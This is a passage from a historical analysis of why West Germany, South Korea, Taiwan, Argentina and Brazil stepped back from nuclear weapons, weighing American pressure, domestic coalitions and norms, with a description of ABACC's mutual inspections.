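The United States found it harder to reassure West Germany than to threaten it. American officials had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give the West Germans a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of their own. When President Lyndon Johnson abandoned the idea, West Germany again showed interest in nuclear weapons. Miller points out that Gerzhoy first presents troops and consultation as enough to reassure an ally, but that Gerzhoy's own case suggests the West Germans also wanted some share in control. Miller asks what exactly a protector has to offer, and how many troops are enough.

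Johnson gave up the fleet partly to get a treaty with Moscow. Soviet negotiators had long refused any non-proliferation agreement that would let West Germany share control of nuclear weapons. In late 1966 the two sides settled on wording that forbade nuclear-armed states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. This ruled out the Multilateral Force but not the American warheads in Europe, which stayed in American custody. In August 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the NPT.

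Some scholars conclude from this history that the NPT was essentially a bargain between the superpowers, made largely to keep West Germany non-nuclear. Each would restrain its own allies, and the treaty would make the arrangement look general. This explains the first two articles well, since the negotiators could not settle their wording until they had dealt with the German question. It does not fully explain American motives, because China's nuclear test in 1964 had also alarmed Washington about India and Japan, and the Americans pressed Israel to sign as well. It also does not explain why dozens of states with no part in the German quarrel joined within a few years.

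West Germans thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty was aimed at them. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in December 1966, publicly complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers, and his government did not sign. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the next month. The American troop presence and American wishes had changed little since September, so domestic politics explains the date better than Gerzhoy's coercion theory does. The case for coercion is stronger for the earlier years, when conservative governments wanted to keep a nuclear option but depended on the American garrison. Even then, the bomb the Americans were trying to prevent may have been unlikely, as their own intelligence agencies had judged in 1964.

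### Park Chung-hee's Project 890

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had a more immediate reason to doubt the Americans. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and it left in 1971. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites the historian Se Young Jang, who calls this decision a major catalyst for Park's interest in the bomb. Park had also seen the United States respond cautiously to North Korean attacks in 1968 and 1969, including a commando raid on his residence, the Blue House. In 1971 Nixon opened talks with China without consulting Park.

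It is unclear when Park decided to seek nuclear weapons. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives reported in 1978 that a secret body, the Weapons Exploitation Committee, had voted unanimously in the early 1970s to develop them. O Won-chol, who ran the defence industry, recalled that Park told him in early 1972 to obtain the technology. The CIA wrote in June 1978 that Park alone decided to proceed, in late 1974, after a vague briefing. Each account may be true of a different stage. Park's papers might settle the matter, but nobody is sure what happened to them after his assassination in 1979.

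*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) drew attention to the little-known CIA report, which describes a badly run South Korean programme. The Agency for Defense Development, a military research body, ran it under the name Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead, and the CIA judged that they made little progress because of "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976. No one in the government ever wrote a study of the advantages and drawbacks of having nuclear weapons.

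Above all, the project lacked plutonium. South Korea was negotiating to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from the French firm Saint-Gobain, a Belgian plant for making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, and two kinds of reactor from Canada. One of these was a research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its test in May 1974. South Korean officials said that the French plant was for study and was too small to matter. In October 1975 the American deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, told the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, and Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating".

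### What the Americans threatened, and when

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. That November, State Department officials warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that South Korea could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated safeguards. But in January 1975 the American intelligence agencies estimated that South Korea might need up to ten years to build a weapon and a missile to carry it.

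The United States first tried to limit the fuel that South Korea could reprocess. It told South Korea that their nuclear cooperation agreement gave Washington a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in American-built reactors, and South Korea accepted this reading in the summer of 1975. Canada negotiated a similar veto over the fuel for its own reactor. With both vetoes in place, the French plant would have had very little fuel it could lawfully reprocess.

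The next form of pressure was financial. In July 1975, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum by Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, described a State Department plan to warn Seoul that it could lose an American loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor, if it went ahead with the French purchase. In the full memorandum, which the Wilson Center has published, they thought South Korea could probably be persuaded to postpone the plant, but they were pessimistic about the longer term because "the basic incentives for ROK nuclear weapons development will remain". They also complained that the State Department assumed it could keep the dispute separate from the defence of South Korea. In a later version, they added that a South Korean plant would lead North Korea to ask its allies for one too.

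The following month, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Park in Seoul that a breach of the NPT would destroy the alliance, according to *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi 2013). Park replied that he would keep to the treaty. At the same meeting, Schlesinger said he foresaw no basic change in American troop levels until 1977. This is close to the pairing of threat and promise that Gerzhoy describes, but Schlesinger's warning was about breaking the treaty, and buying a French plant under safeguards would not have broken it.

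On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel the contract. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, told him that South Korea was jeopardising the Kori-2 loan and perhaps all future American support for its nuclear power programme. Lho asked why the United States let Japan reprocess when Japan had not even ratified the NPT. He refused again on 23 October.

Habib and Lord (1975), two of Kissinger's advisers, wrote the fullest surviving account of what the United States was prepared to threaten. Their memorandum of 18 November, *Korean Reprocessing*, proposed telling South Korea that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Kori-2 credits, and future nuclear cooperation between the governments would suffer. They expressly ruled out cutting off fuel already under contract, ending private nuclear trade, or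 making "threats to our political and security relationship". Yet they also wanted the ambassador to stress how much cancellation mattered to "our overall bilateral relationship", a phrase that would almost certainly have made South Korean officials think of the American troops in their country.

Other American officials disagreed with parts of this plan. Sneider wanted to ask Park for a delay of two or three years while hinting that Washington understood his wish for a nuclear option. Habib and Lord objected that this would appear to approve Park's weapons plan. They thought that the South Koreans were partly bluffing and that Seoul expected the Americans to back down. The State Department's science bureau was unsure whether Park had firmly decided on a bomb, and questioned how far the United States could properly press an NPT member to give up a small plant.

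They were probably right about the second point. The CIA later reported that Park's staff had compared their country with Israel, which continued to receive American military aid although Washington suspected it of developing nuclear weapons, and had concluded that the Americans would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability as well. This helps explain why an ally would start a programme if it could foresee the threats, a question Miller puts to Gerzhoy. Miller suggests that the United States had no firm reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s, and the staff's reasoning indicates that it still lacked one in Seoul in 1975.

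Kissinger chose the tougher approach on 2 December. Choi believes the turning point was Habib's visit to Seoul a week later, and suggests that Habib may have threatened Park with sanctions in person. The embassy's report, *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), gives a milder version, in which Habib raised the plant with Park's chief secretary after meeting Park and urged him to cancel the contract. On 10 December, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider reported warning the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications".

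The South Koreans then asked for details of the help they would get if they cancelled. Kissinger suspected a delaying tactic. In the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a cable of 19 December, he told Sneider to see Park as soon as possible unless the government agreed to cancel. Sneider was to ask whether South Korea would risk both the offer of help and the two countries' "mutuality of interest". Kissinger was willing to let Park save face, for example by discussing a plant to make reactor fuel, but preferred that South Korea first promise to abandon reprocessing.

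Sneider reported progress on 14 January 1976. Ten days later, Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Canadian help was essential because South Korea wanted the Canadian power reactor. French acquiescence was also essential, because Park could otherwise have bought from France. The French had told the Americans that they would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided Saint-Gobain recovered its costs of about $4 million. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* treats persuading allies to give up profitable nuclear exports as a precondition for the American-led regime.

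According to Choi, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned in May 1976 that the United States would review its support for South Korea if Park kept pursuing the plant. This is the most explicit threat to the wider relationship in the episode, but Choi's source is a 1995 interview in a Korean magazine, which is weaker evidence than the cables. Hayes and Moon also describe meetings at which American officials told the Blue House and the cabinet that the programme endangered the alliance.

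Park's retreat took most of a year. The CIA dated the end of the French negotiations to January 1976. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry files also date his change of mind to early that year. Choi finds that Seoul told Sneider of the formal cancellation only by mid-September. Park suspended Project 890 in December.

On 18 August, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a poplar in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Three days later, American and South Korean troops cut down the tree, with bombers and warships in support. Choi thinks this show of force restored some of Park's confidence and made it easier for him to cancel. It came too late to explain the change in January, but it may well have affected the decisions in September and December. According to the CIA, the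 programme was also suspended because the weapons researchers had performed badly and South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb.

### The work that went on until 1981

In January 1977, within a week of taking office, President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw American ground troops. These plans removed part of the reassurance that had accompanied American threats. South Korean officials and newspapers began to talk openly about a nuclear option in May, and in September the government let its missile engineers resume work. They test-fired a modified American missile in April 1978.

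The CIA searched for a revived bomb project that year and found no evidence of weapon design, enrichment, reprocessing or a stockpile of fissile material. But the former warhead designers were now working on high explosives, and South Korea had bought lasers that might be useful for enriching uranium. Many of the researchers believed that, while they obeyed the Americans on specific projects, some work "can and should be undertaken to keep Seoul's nuclear option open". Other South Korean leaders tolerated this hedging, in Levite's sense of the term, because it committed them to nothing.

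Carter's own advisers, as well as Park, resisted the withdrawal, according to the History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. Carter gave up the plan in 1979. In October of that year the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot Park dead. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup, badly needed American recognition. In 1981 he shrank the nuclear research institute and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile work, which helped him win the support of the new American president, Ronald Reagan. A new leader made the final break, as the domestic-politics explanation would predict, but he made it because he needed the United States, South Korea's protector.

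### Taiwan, 1976 to 1988

Taiwan's programme began after China's nuclear test in 1964. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, from Thinking Taiwan, notes that the CIA drew a direct link between the test and the founding of the military institute that housed the first weapons work. Chiang Kai-shek's government doubted that the American deterrent would stop a nuclear attack on the island. American officials knew of Taiwan's efforts by June 1966. Taiwan joined the NPT in 1970, and meanwhile bought a research reactor from Canada and built a small reprocessing laboratory.

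American pressure did much to limit the expansion of this reprocessing work, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, but Chinese diplomats privately accused the Americans of supporting Taiwan's nuclear ambitions.

IAEA inspections in 1976 gave the Americans new cause for alarm. Liao (2016), in *The position of Taiwan’s military not to develop nuclear weapons stays*, reports that in September Taiwan's leader, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, pledged not to develop reprocessing facilities. American officials considered the pledge insufficient. In 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan temporarily shut down the research reactor and dismantle its reprocessing facilities, and in 1978 it confronted the government again. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes a dependent ally that resisted hard and "kept Washington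 guessing whether it had really given them up". The Taipei Times (2007) concluded from the same documents that the pressure worked, "though not without setbacks". The success was temporary, since Taiwan was working on nuclear weapons again in the 1980s.

The American guarantee to Taiwan weakened when the United States recognised the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. If states seek nuclear weapons for security, Taiwan should have wanted a bomb more after this, and it apparently did. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer, later said that the armed forces planned to hide small nuclear weapons in the extra fuel tanks of Taiwanese fighters and use them against China. Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* takes this account from a book of interviews with him.

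Chang was also a CIA informant. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, he fled to the United States in January 1988, and the Americans used his information to press Taiwan into closing the programme. Chang told Focus Taiwan that he had feared what ambitious politicians might do with the weapons. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* lists State Department papers on decommissioning the research reactor, dated 21 March 1988, and on shipping its heavy water to the United States, dated May and June. Losing the reactor and its heavy water would have made restarting the programme much harder for Taiwan than it had been after any of its promises in the 1970s.

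Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January, within days of Chang's flight, and his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him. The Americans already had Chang and removed the equipment themselves, which suggests that their pressure mattered more than the change of president, although Lee, a civilian, may have been less attached to the project than Chiang was. The United States no longer had a defence treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, but it still sold the island weapons, and by the mid-1980s six American-built reactors produced about half of Taiwan's electricity.

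### Exports, the treaty and the fear of punishment

The political scientist Etel Solingen, who explains nuclear choices by the coalitions that keep governments in power, argues that export-led growth made the leaders of South Korea and Taiwan vulnerable to such threats. A government that depends on foreign markets, loans and investment has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than one that has closed its economy. South Korea looks vulnerable in this way, since by 1978 it had committed about five billion dollars to nuclear power and the US Export-Import Bank was financing most of it. The CIA also found officials who opposed the weapons programme in the economic planning board, the electricity company and the foreign ministry, which is roughly where Solingen would expect opposition.

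The order of events fits Solingen's argument less well. Park had been promoting exports since the 1960s and still started Project 890. The officials who opposed it had accepted it passively until late 1975, when American threats were already arriving, and the argument that prevailed was that the project endangered the alliance. Hayes and Moon add that the CIA may have misread the politics, because it named O Won-chol as an opponent while other accounts describe him as one of the programme's chief protectors. Habib and Lord proposed withholding reactor credits, not restricting South Korean exports, and the country would have needed American troops even with a closed economy. Export-led growth probably made the financial threats more painful and gave some officials a reason to listen. In Taiwan, the effect of export-led growth is even harder to separate from that of military dependence, because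 the United States was the main supplier of arms and nuclear fuel as well as a major export market.

Joining the NPT did not stop Taiwan or South Korea from working towards nuclear weapons. Taiwan did its reprocessing work after joining. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, while Park was enlarging Project 890. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that it ratified largely because Canada had made this a condition for selling it a reactor. In one cable, the State Department said the basic issue was whether Seoul would give adequate assurance that it really meant to observe the treaty.

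The treaty still had practical effects. It brought inspectors to the spent fuel, so South Korea could hardly have diverted plutonium without a high risk of discovery. It also gave Schlesinger a promise to hold Park to. South Korea's intelligence service and defence ministry had opposed ratification, presumably because they expected it to constrain them. But membership also gave Seoul a good argument for keeping the French plant, since the NPT promises its members civilian nuclear technology and does not forbid reprocessing. The American science bureau hesitated for this reason.

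None of this amounts to an internalised norm. A government that thinks nuclear weapons are wrong for a state like itself will forgo them even when it could get away with building them, while one that fears losing its protector will forgo them only as long as the fear lasts. The difference shows when the penalty shrinks or discovery seems unlikely. Park told the *Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American umbrella. When Carter began to withdraw American troops, the missile work resumed and the talk of a bomb returned. Taiwan made a promise in 1976, but the Americans had cause to confront it again in both 1977 and 1978.

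Germany, by contrast, may have developed something like a norm against having nuclear weapons since 1969. Calls for German tactical nuclear weapons returned in January 2026, as Europeans doubted American protection, but a poll soon afterwards found that most Germans opposed their country having nuclear weapons. If there is such a norm, it developed too late to explain much of what Adenauer and Kiesinger did under pressure.

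American threats increased the penalties for seeking a bomb without removing the reasons for wanting one, as Lodal and Elliott had warned. Governments therefore had reason to hedge by giving up the plant that the Americans objected to but keeping the engineers, the explosives laboratory and the missiles in case the United States withdrew its protection. They could also use the option in negotiations. Choi argues that Park came to treat his programme as a bargaining chip for a firmer American commitment, and a government that can bargain this way has little reason to give up the option. West Germany had less need for secrecy. In 1970 it joined Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge for power stations. In June 1975, a month after ratifying the NPT, it agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology.

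## Argentina and Brazil step back together, 1979–1998

Brazil got far less from West Germany than the 1975 agreement had offered. In 1978 the United States persuaded the Germans to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015). That year Congress also banned nuclear exports to countries that refused safeguards on all their nuclear work. Argentina and Brazil, both outside the NPT, refused. Neither hosted American troops that Washington could threaten to withdraw, so it could threaten little besides their imports. Both governments responded by developing enrichment at home, partly in secret.

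For their book, the editors brought retired officials from both countries to Rio de Janeiro in March 2012 and questioned them about declassified cables, some of which the officials had drafted. The editors warn that the officials tended to remember cooperation as smoother than the cables show. Both governments have an interest in that version, because they use their joint arrangements to fend off stricter inspections.

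### Enrichment plants and a test shaft

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1950, ran all the country's nuclear work. Three successive naval officers led it for about thirty years, through repeated changes of government. Carasales (1999), a retired Argentine ambassador, points out in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* that most of its staff were civilians. In *Nuclear Development and the Shaping of an Independent Argentine Foreign Policy, 1950-1990*, Sheinin (2005) quotes with some sympathy Solingen's description of the commission as a "maverick agency" that used the political chaos to impose its own agenda. The commission opened a German-designed power reactor in 1974 and a Canadian one in 1983, and accepted safeguards on both.

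In November 1983 the outgoing military government announced that Argentina could also enrich uranium, at a plant it had kept secret at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Officials said they had built it because the Carter administration had suspended fuel supplies for a reactor that Argentina was exporting to Peru. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that it has to pass through a great many, which takes a lot of electricity. A Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it was too small for enrichment on any significant scale.

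Brazil had a civilian programme under safeguards and, from 1979, a "parallel" one without inspections. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets. They bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. Much of the money came from a deal to send Iraq uranium concentrate in exchange for oil. The navy's centrifuges were the main success, and in September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium.

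The air force, meanwhile, had been drilling at Cachimbo, its remote test range in the Amazon. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts there and said they were for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government told Argentina in an unsigned note that they were for nuclear waste. In September 1990 the new president, Fernando Collor, flew to the site with reporters and threw a shovelful of lime into a shaft about 320 metres deep to mark its closure.

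### Whether either country wanted a bomb

Carasales insists that Argentina had no weapons programme to give up. In his account, the commission wanted to master every stage of making nuclear fuel so that no foreign supplier could cut it off. Refusing full safeguards also helped Argentina bargain. Its negotiators could tell a reluctant exporter that inspectors could visit any plant it sold them, but that Argentina would otherwise build its own and keep inspectors out. Officials told Carasales that this often worked, though he could not identify a particular sale.

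He allows one exception. If Brazil had exploded a nuclear device, Argentina would have felt bound to do the same. He thinks this may be why Argentina defended for so long a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as digging canals, although it had no plans for any. The same device could be used as a weapon, so keeping that right in case Brazil moved first comes close to what Levite calls hedging.

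In an exchange of letters, *Argentina and the Bomb* (Karp and Carasales 2000), the political scientist Aaron Karp argues that Carasales judged his own country too leniently. Karp concedes that nobody has found an order to build a weapon. But he points to the naval officers in charge, the complete fuel cycle and the air force's Condor 2 missile, which he considers hard to explain without a warhead to put on it. In his view, Argentina took whatever technology it could get, and in the 1980s it ran short of money and foreign help. He also worries about the precedent, because a government that must prove intent before acting will usually act too late. Carasales replies that Karp's approach would let powerful states punish others on the basis of rumours.

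Hymans (2009), in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, also disputes the usual view that Argentina's drive for autonomy and resistance to treaties show that it wanted the bomb. He argues that its leaders were proud of their country's technology but did not fear Brazil enough to want a weapon. Hurtado, in *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies*, adds that the United States used the fear of proliferation to protect a market that a few exporters controlled. This commercial motive may explain why American officials were quick to suspect Argentina, but it does not show that they were wrong.

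The evidence so far favours Carasales and Hymans. Karp's argument relies on linking the air force's missile to a fuel programme run by a commission with naval chiefs. No historian has found an Argentine equivalent of the fifty or so people who worked on South Korea's warhead.

It is harder to clear the Brazilian armed forces of seeking a bomb. In September 1985 the army minister, General Leônidas Gonçalves, publicly advocated building nuclear weapons. Five years later the science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page plan for a weapons programme. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that the officers who wanted a bomb never prevailed. The struggle for money and control was won by the navy, which argued against weapons and for submarine engines. Mallea and Spektor read the generals'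 pro-bomb remarks mainly as moves in a contest with Sarney. This is plausible for the speeches but less so for the shafts, which the air force paid for and did not advertise. Brazil probably had a faction working towards a test that the government had not decided to hold.

### Agreement between two military governments

In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to both capitals and made the first proposal that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but the Argentines liked it and returned to it repeatedly.

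At the time the two governments were quarrelling over the water of the Paraná river, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Argentina objected to the dam at the United Nations and elsewhere. Officials tried four times between 1967 and 1979 to reach a nuclear agreement, and failed each time. General João Figueiredo, who became president of Brazil in 1979, had lived in Argentina as a child during his family's exile, and he told everyone he meant to settle the dam dispute within a year. The three countries signed an agreement on the dam that October. In May 1980 Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

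The agreement limited neither country's programme, and little came of it. But it committed two military governments to cooperate in the field where foreigners most expected them to compete. An American intelligence estimate of September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), warned that if one country built a nuclear device, the other might hurry to get its own. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded nearly the opposite, that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

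The governments' handling of the Pilcaniyeu announcement supports the workshop's view. The Argentine president wrote to Figueiredo before making the news public, and Figueiredo sent his congratulations. Brazilian scientists redoubled their own enrichment work, and *Folha* reported on its front page that Argentina could now make a bomb. But Mallea and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials treated the plant as a military threat.

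### The presidents' visits

Raúl Alfonsín took office in December 1983 as Argentina's first elected president in almost eight years and put the foreign ministry in charge of nuclear diplomacy. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. The Argentines agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its government and had to withdraw the offer. Early in 1985 Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil turned him down.

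In October 1985, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. The next month, Alfonsín met Sarney at Iguaçu, on the border. The Argentines had again asked for bilateral safeguards and the Brazilians had again refused, but the two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. Alfonsín then asked to see the Itaipu dam, and they visited it together.

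Sarney toured the plant in July 1987 at Alfonsín's invitation. Before announcing Brazil's own enrichment that September, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person. In April 1988 Alfonsín toured the navy's centrifuge plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo, and in November Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. Ricupero recalled that Brazil's success with enrichment made the sceptics in its nuclear establishment easier to persuade, because "it was as if we had tied the game". So greater nuclear latency made restraint easier, though it could just as well have started an arms race.

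Mallea's co-editors give much of the credit to trust between the leaders. Some such trust probably helped, since each president let the other country's experts into a facility his own officers would have preferred to keep closed. But the two men met only occasionally and shared no language, and both had domestic political uses for the visits. Sarney, who had become president only because president-elect Tancredo Neves died before taking office, used the friendship to assert himself against the armed forces. The visits were also limited as verification, because a president walking through a plant cannot tell whether a kilogram of uranium is missing, and neither country had promised to let the other's experts return.

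### Binding limits, 1990–1998

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989 and Collor president of Brazil the following March. On 28 November 1990, again at Iguaçu, they jointly renounced nuclear weapons and promised to create a common inspection system, accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material and join the regional treaty. A treaty of 18 July 1991 made the renunciation binding and extended it to "peaceful" explosions. It also created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

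In December the two governments and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Carasales explains that they brought in outsiders because no third country could check a purely bilateral system, and a suspicious one might have thought the two neighbours were covering for each other.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Brazil had ratified it on conditions that kept it from taking effect there, and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. After the members amended the inspection rules in 1992, both countries fully accepted the treaty in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995. Brazil at first argued that it had already accepted stricter obligations than the NPT required, but it joined in 1998.

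### How the neighbours inspect each other

ABACC has its headquarters in Rio and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear bodies. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Each plant keeps batch-by-batch accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to its national authority, which passes them to ABACC. The inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, measure radiation, and check the seals and cameras left by earlier inspectors.

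The central calculation is a balance over a set period, often a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured material should be exactly zero at a store of sealed fuel rods, but it rarely is at an enrichment plant, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. If it is, someone may have diverted material, and the plant's operator has to explain the difference. The IAEA usually inspects alongside ABACC but has to reach its own conclusions.

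Argentine and Brazilian specialists who inspect each other's plants learn how they work and who runs them, as well as checking the accounts of nuclear material. Neither country has to feel that only foreigners from the nuclear powers are judging it. But the accounts cover only the material a government has declared, so they would not reveal a secret plant with its own supply of uranium.

### Threat, coalition and norm

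Dunlap, a historian of both programmes, writes that their development and the diplomacy around it "defy most models". The order of events does pose problems for each of the three explanations.

The security explanation fits events up to 1982 well. The two armies had plans for fighting each other, but neither government believed the other was close to a bomb, and in late 1978 Argentina was much nearer to war with Chile. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and by June it had lost them to Britain, a nuclear-armed state. The United States, the only country that could have protected Argentina, had backed Britain. If threats make states want nuclear weapons, Argentina should have wanted them much more after the war.

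After Argentina lost the Falklands War, interest in nuclear weapons rose among some officers, who discussed whether the weapons could help recover the islands. Carasales admits that some citizens wished for a bomb for the only time in the country's history, but he argues that a few Argentine weapons would not have frightened Britain, which had many more and better ones. Britain was also not threatening the Argentine mainland, so the purpose of a bomb would have been to retake territory, for which nuclear weapons are poorly suited. At home, the defeat took away the armed forces' power to pursue a bomb, because it discredited the officers most likely to want nuclear weapons and brought in a president who was suspicious of them.

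Solingen credits the coalitions behind Menem and Collor, who opened their economies and needed foreign investors and lenders. Mallea and colleagues object that she starts her account too late, since two generals signed the 1980 agreement and most of the visits took place before either economy opened. That is a fair objection to any claim that liberalisation began the cooperation. But everything the two countries did before 1990 was easy to reverse, and they made the commitments they could not easily escape soon after Menem and Collor took office. By then both finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes drained the budget and deterred investors.

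Solingen's theory explains the two countries' global commitments better than their regional ones. Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections in 1985, well before Argentina opened its economy, but Brazil refused. By 1990 two things had changed in Brazil. Collor was opening the economy, and as the first directly elected president in three decades, he could overrule the armed forces as Sarney could not. Because these changes came together, we cannot tell from the Brazilian case how much each mattered. In Argentina, civilian rule preceded economic opening. It was enough to make Alfonsín want bilateral inspections, but he still rejected the NPT and full IAEA safeguards. Argentina accepted those only under Menem, and of the nine reasons Carasales lists for the change, he ranks Menem's alignment with the United States first.

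Both governments had long denounced the NPT as discriminatory. In 1978 the Argentine junta's foreign minister praised the Tlatelolco treaty because it "does not recognize a category of privileged countries". If the two governments objected to the NPT's inequality rather than to forgoing the bomb, that would explain why they accepted equivalent limits from each other. But Argentina waited another sixteen years to ratify Tlatelolco, which treats all its Latin American members alike, so it must also have been unwilling to give up the option of building a bomb, or to admit inspectors, or both.

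There is little sign that Argentines came to think nuclear weapons wrong for a country like theirs. In a poll of Greater Buenos Aires that Carasales commissioned in 1996, 40 per cent agreed with closing off the option, 38 per cent would have kept it open and 9 per cent thought Argentina should have built the weapons. Carasales suspects that this one poll misrepresents public feeling. In his account, Argentina joined the NPT, despite the treaty having the same faults as in 1968, because almost every country now belonged to it and staying out would have left Argentina among a handful of states that had, or wanted, the bomb. A norm can influence a government this way even if few of its citizens share it.

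### Brazil's submarine

In the 1980s, Brazil's navy preferred a nuclear-powered submarine to a bomb, and it is still working on the submarine. The Falklands War had given its admirals a good argument for building one. After a British nuclear-powered submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, Argentina's main surface ships stayed near the Argentine coast for the rest of the war. The NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear explosives but does not forbid nuclear propulsion. None of these members has yet operated a nuclear-powered submarine.

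The submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). It is behind schedule even though the navy's nuclear programme became Brazil's largest military investment in 2025 (Carmini, 2026, *Programa nuclear de la Marina pasa a liderar las inversiones militares*). In September 2026 the state manufacturer Nuclep finished its work on a test section of the hull. Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE PARA A CONSTRUÇÃO DO SUBMARINO* gives the vessel's official description as a "conventionally armed" nuclear submarine.

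President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva visited Aramar on 19 August and defended enrichment for peaceful purposes as a matter of national sovereignty (RTP, *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*, 2026). A week later the politician Renan Santos argued on television for a Brazilian atomic bomb. According to Gallas (*Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*, 2026), Brazil has no bomb because of the cost and because it faces no foreign threat. Building one would also require changing the 1988 constitution, which allows only peaceful nuclear activities.

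The submarine's fuel will be hard to inspect because it will spend long periods at sea inside a warship whose design is secret. The 1991 agreement requires Brazil to negotiate special procedures for this fuel, and Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022. Brazil also refuses the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which Sweden accepted in 1998. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and the navy wants to protect its centrifuge designs. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind screens, and after months of argument the IAEA settled for seeing the pipes and valves around them. The main group of nuclear exporters eased the pressure on Brazil in 2011 by accepting ABACC, for the time being, as an alternative to the protocol. But ABACC checks the uranium that Brazil declares,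 whereas the protocol would help the IAEA look for undeclared plants like those Argentina and Brazil built in the early 1980s.

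## South Africa builds six bombs and dismantles them, 1971–1993

Like Argentina and Brazil, South Africa started with uranium mines, good engineers and no commitment to the NPT, but unlike them it went on to build nuclear weapons, completing six. Its white minority government was still building them in 1989, when it decided to dismantle them all.

### From mining explosives to weapons

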